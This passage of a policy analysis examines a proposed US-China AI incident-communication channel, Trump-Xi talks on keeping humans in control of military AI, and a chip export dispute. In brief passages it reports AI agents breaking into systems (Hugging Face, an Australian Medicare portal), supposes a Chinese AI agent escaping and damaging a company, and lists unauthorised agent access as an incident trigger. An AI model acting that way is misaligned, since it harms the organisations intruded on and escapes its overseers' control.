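The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Officers might therefore use the military line instead of the AI channel if a drone swarm malfunctioned in the South China Sea. They would need to know in advance which line to use, especially if they could not tell whether software or a commander had caused the swarm's behaviour.

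Neither text limits what either country may train or deploy. Bessent's proposal remained only as a promise to build something. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to share practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as well as testing methods. He still described the channel as one the governments had agreed to establish.

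Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The details of the channel were due for discussion that day, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the channel nor a session of the dialogue, but reports Xi saying that the two countries should co-ordinate more closely on AI safety and always keep AI under human control.

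Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as calling this very important. Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

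VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that none of the written statements after the meeting included the military agreement. Xinhua attributes the line about human control to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish it. But the commitment is harder to rely on than the one from Lima, because only one government has stated it publicly, and only in an interview.

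Its meaning is also uncertain. Bessent first spoke of "any" military decision and then of "major" operations. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor's approval. A rule covering every military decision would prohibit this, but a rule covering only major operations probably would not. The word "involved" is vague too, since it could describe an officer who plans an attack for a week or one who has ten seconds to approve a computer's choice of target.

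TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted in late November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Monitoring would be very difficult, because a missile launched by software looks the same from outside as one launched by an officer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. In September, the Pentagon announced plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its own use of AI and drones.

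Liao agreed with the two presidents about the danger. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machines unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for people. He added that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Writing such scenarios together would be a useful task for the dialogue, since Chinese and American officers could discuss a hypothetical error without revealing how their own systems work.

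### What is known about the channel

The September texts leave most practical questions to later negotiations. Officials and analysts have since suggested some answers.

| Question | September texts | What officials or analysts have added |
|---|---|---|
| Does it operate? | The two sides agreed to establish it | No public report of it operating by the end of November |
| Who staffs it? | Not covered | Paul Triolo expects dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutions or new regulators |
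| What triggers a message? | An "incident", which neither text defines | Washington proposed national security events; Triolo suggests an agent's unauthorised access, and Kyle Chan serious physical or economic harm |
| What must a message contain? | Not covered | No official description |
| Who hears about it? | Not covered | Melanie Sisson wants the leaders told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command |
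| What follows a message? | Not covered | No official description |

Sisson, a security researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that she divides incidents into AI research accidents and deliberate attacks using AI. Elmgren and Koh would exclude attacks by states from their proposed channel. Sisson's division is easier to apply at first, because a victim can call before knowing whether the incident was deliberate. But if the channel carried accusations as well as warnings, a government might stop answering, as China has done on other lines.

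Triolo thinks that a channel could stay useful when tensions rise, but that whether it lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. For example, if Beijing told Washington about a flaw in a Chinese model and read about it in an American newspaper the next day, Beijing would probably say much less the next time.

Analysts' expectations for the dialogue were low from the start. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought each side could realistically aim to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He pointed out that the United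 States is ahead in AI, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Tsinghua CISS suggests that AI-enabled bioterrorism might be an easier topic. As AI becomes more capable, it could give small groups or individuals biological abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and neither country would benefit. The governments could discuss this risk without either admitting a mistake. They would need to be careful about detail, though, because a precise account of what a model can do for a terrorist would also inform a state's weapons scientists.

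Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Reuters expects that they will need to settle tariff cuts and the trade truce there, which will leave less time for AI. The two governments could still publicly name the responsible agencies at the summit, which would be the first public evidence that someone is building the channel.

### Talks during a chip dispute

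On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Foreign Ministry called the rule a typical case of economic coercion, according to HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*, a Japanese version of a CNN story. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day before Trump arrived.

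Beijing went ahead with the summit, and AI safety stayed on the agenda. Xi met Trump at the airport, breaking nearly five decades of precedent. By contrast, China called off several military dialogues after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. The weeks around the chip rule are therefore good evidence that AI safety talks can continue during a serious dispute over AI itself.

They are weaker evidence that Beijing values the AI talks for their own sake. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls. On that view, Xi had to keep the meeting whatever he thought about incident channels. China also has little need to retaliate by cutting off a safety dialogue, because it has a much stronger option in restricting rare earths, metals that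 the electronics industry needs. It controls most of the supply, and its exports of them to the United States were about 75 per cent below their earlier level even after a trade deal.

Neither side offered to slow AI development. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and after returning home he repeated that whoever wins in AI wins. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. China's published accounts of the September and November meetings contain no proposal to slow development, and Beijing has been promoting AI across its economy through its AI Plus initiative.

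Bessent argued on CNBC that there was no contradiction, because keeping a human involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition. His argument is plausible for a ban on autonomous attacks, which either country could accept whether it was ahead or behind, but less plausible for exchanging test methods. The chip rule is meant to keep Chinese developers behind, and a Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether American questions about Chinese models serve the same purpose.

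Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called Shenzhen the friendliest of the presidents' three meetings that year but did not expect summits to change American competition with China. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, wanted the two governments to manage the dispute over the new rule before it damaged relations further. Neither treated the AI agreement as a sign that the rivalry was easing.

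### A warning under these conditions

In the autumn's diplomacy, both leaders wanted to meet and chose when to do so. An AI accident would come without notice and might embarrass one of them. The talks so far are therefore weak evidence about whether one government would warn the other of an accident, whether the other would answer, or whether anyone would believe the warning.

Rivalry gives both governments a reason not to tell each other about AI incidents. On CNBC, Bessent claimed that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" and used this to argue that American developers must stay ahead. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and damaged an American company, a prompt notice from Beijing would support his argument and perhaps the case for tighter chip controls. The known break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal involved OpenAI's models, and notifying Beijing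 of another American incident would further weaken the claim that American models are the safe ones.

Whether the other side would answer may depend too much on Trump and Xi. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would have no trouble while the two of them were running things. Trump has two years left in office, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January want stricter controls on chips. Godek and Elmgren found that American and Chinese officials can keep up a dialogue about shared risks when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides see some value in taking part. The AI dialogue so far has no published schedule beyond November, and its subject, "risks and benefits", is broad.

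The hardest part would be getting the other side to believe the message. In the hospital case, Washington would be telling Chinese officials that nobody had ordered the intrusion, just after it had cut Chinese companies off from rented chips and while its Treasury secretary was calling Chinese models dangerous. The officials could check the network addresses in the message, but they would have no earlier messages to compare it with. VOA's experts suggested that the two sides begin by exchanging information about recent incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a good first choice because most of the facts are already public. Chinese officials could compare the American account with METR's report and see how candid Washington was about an American company's failure.
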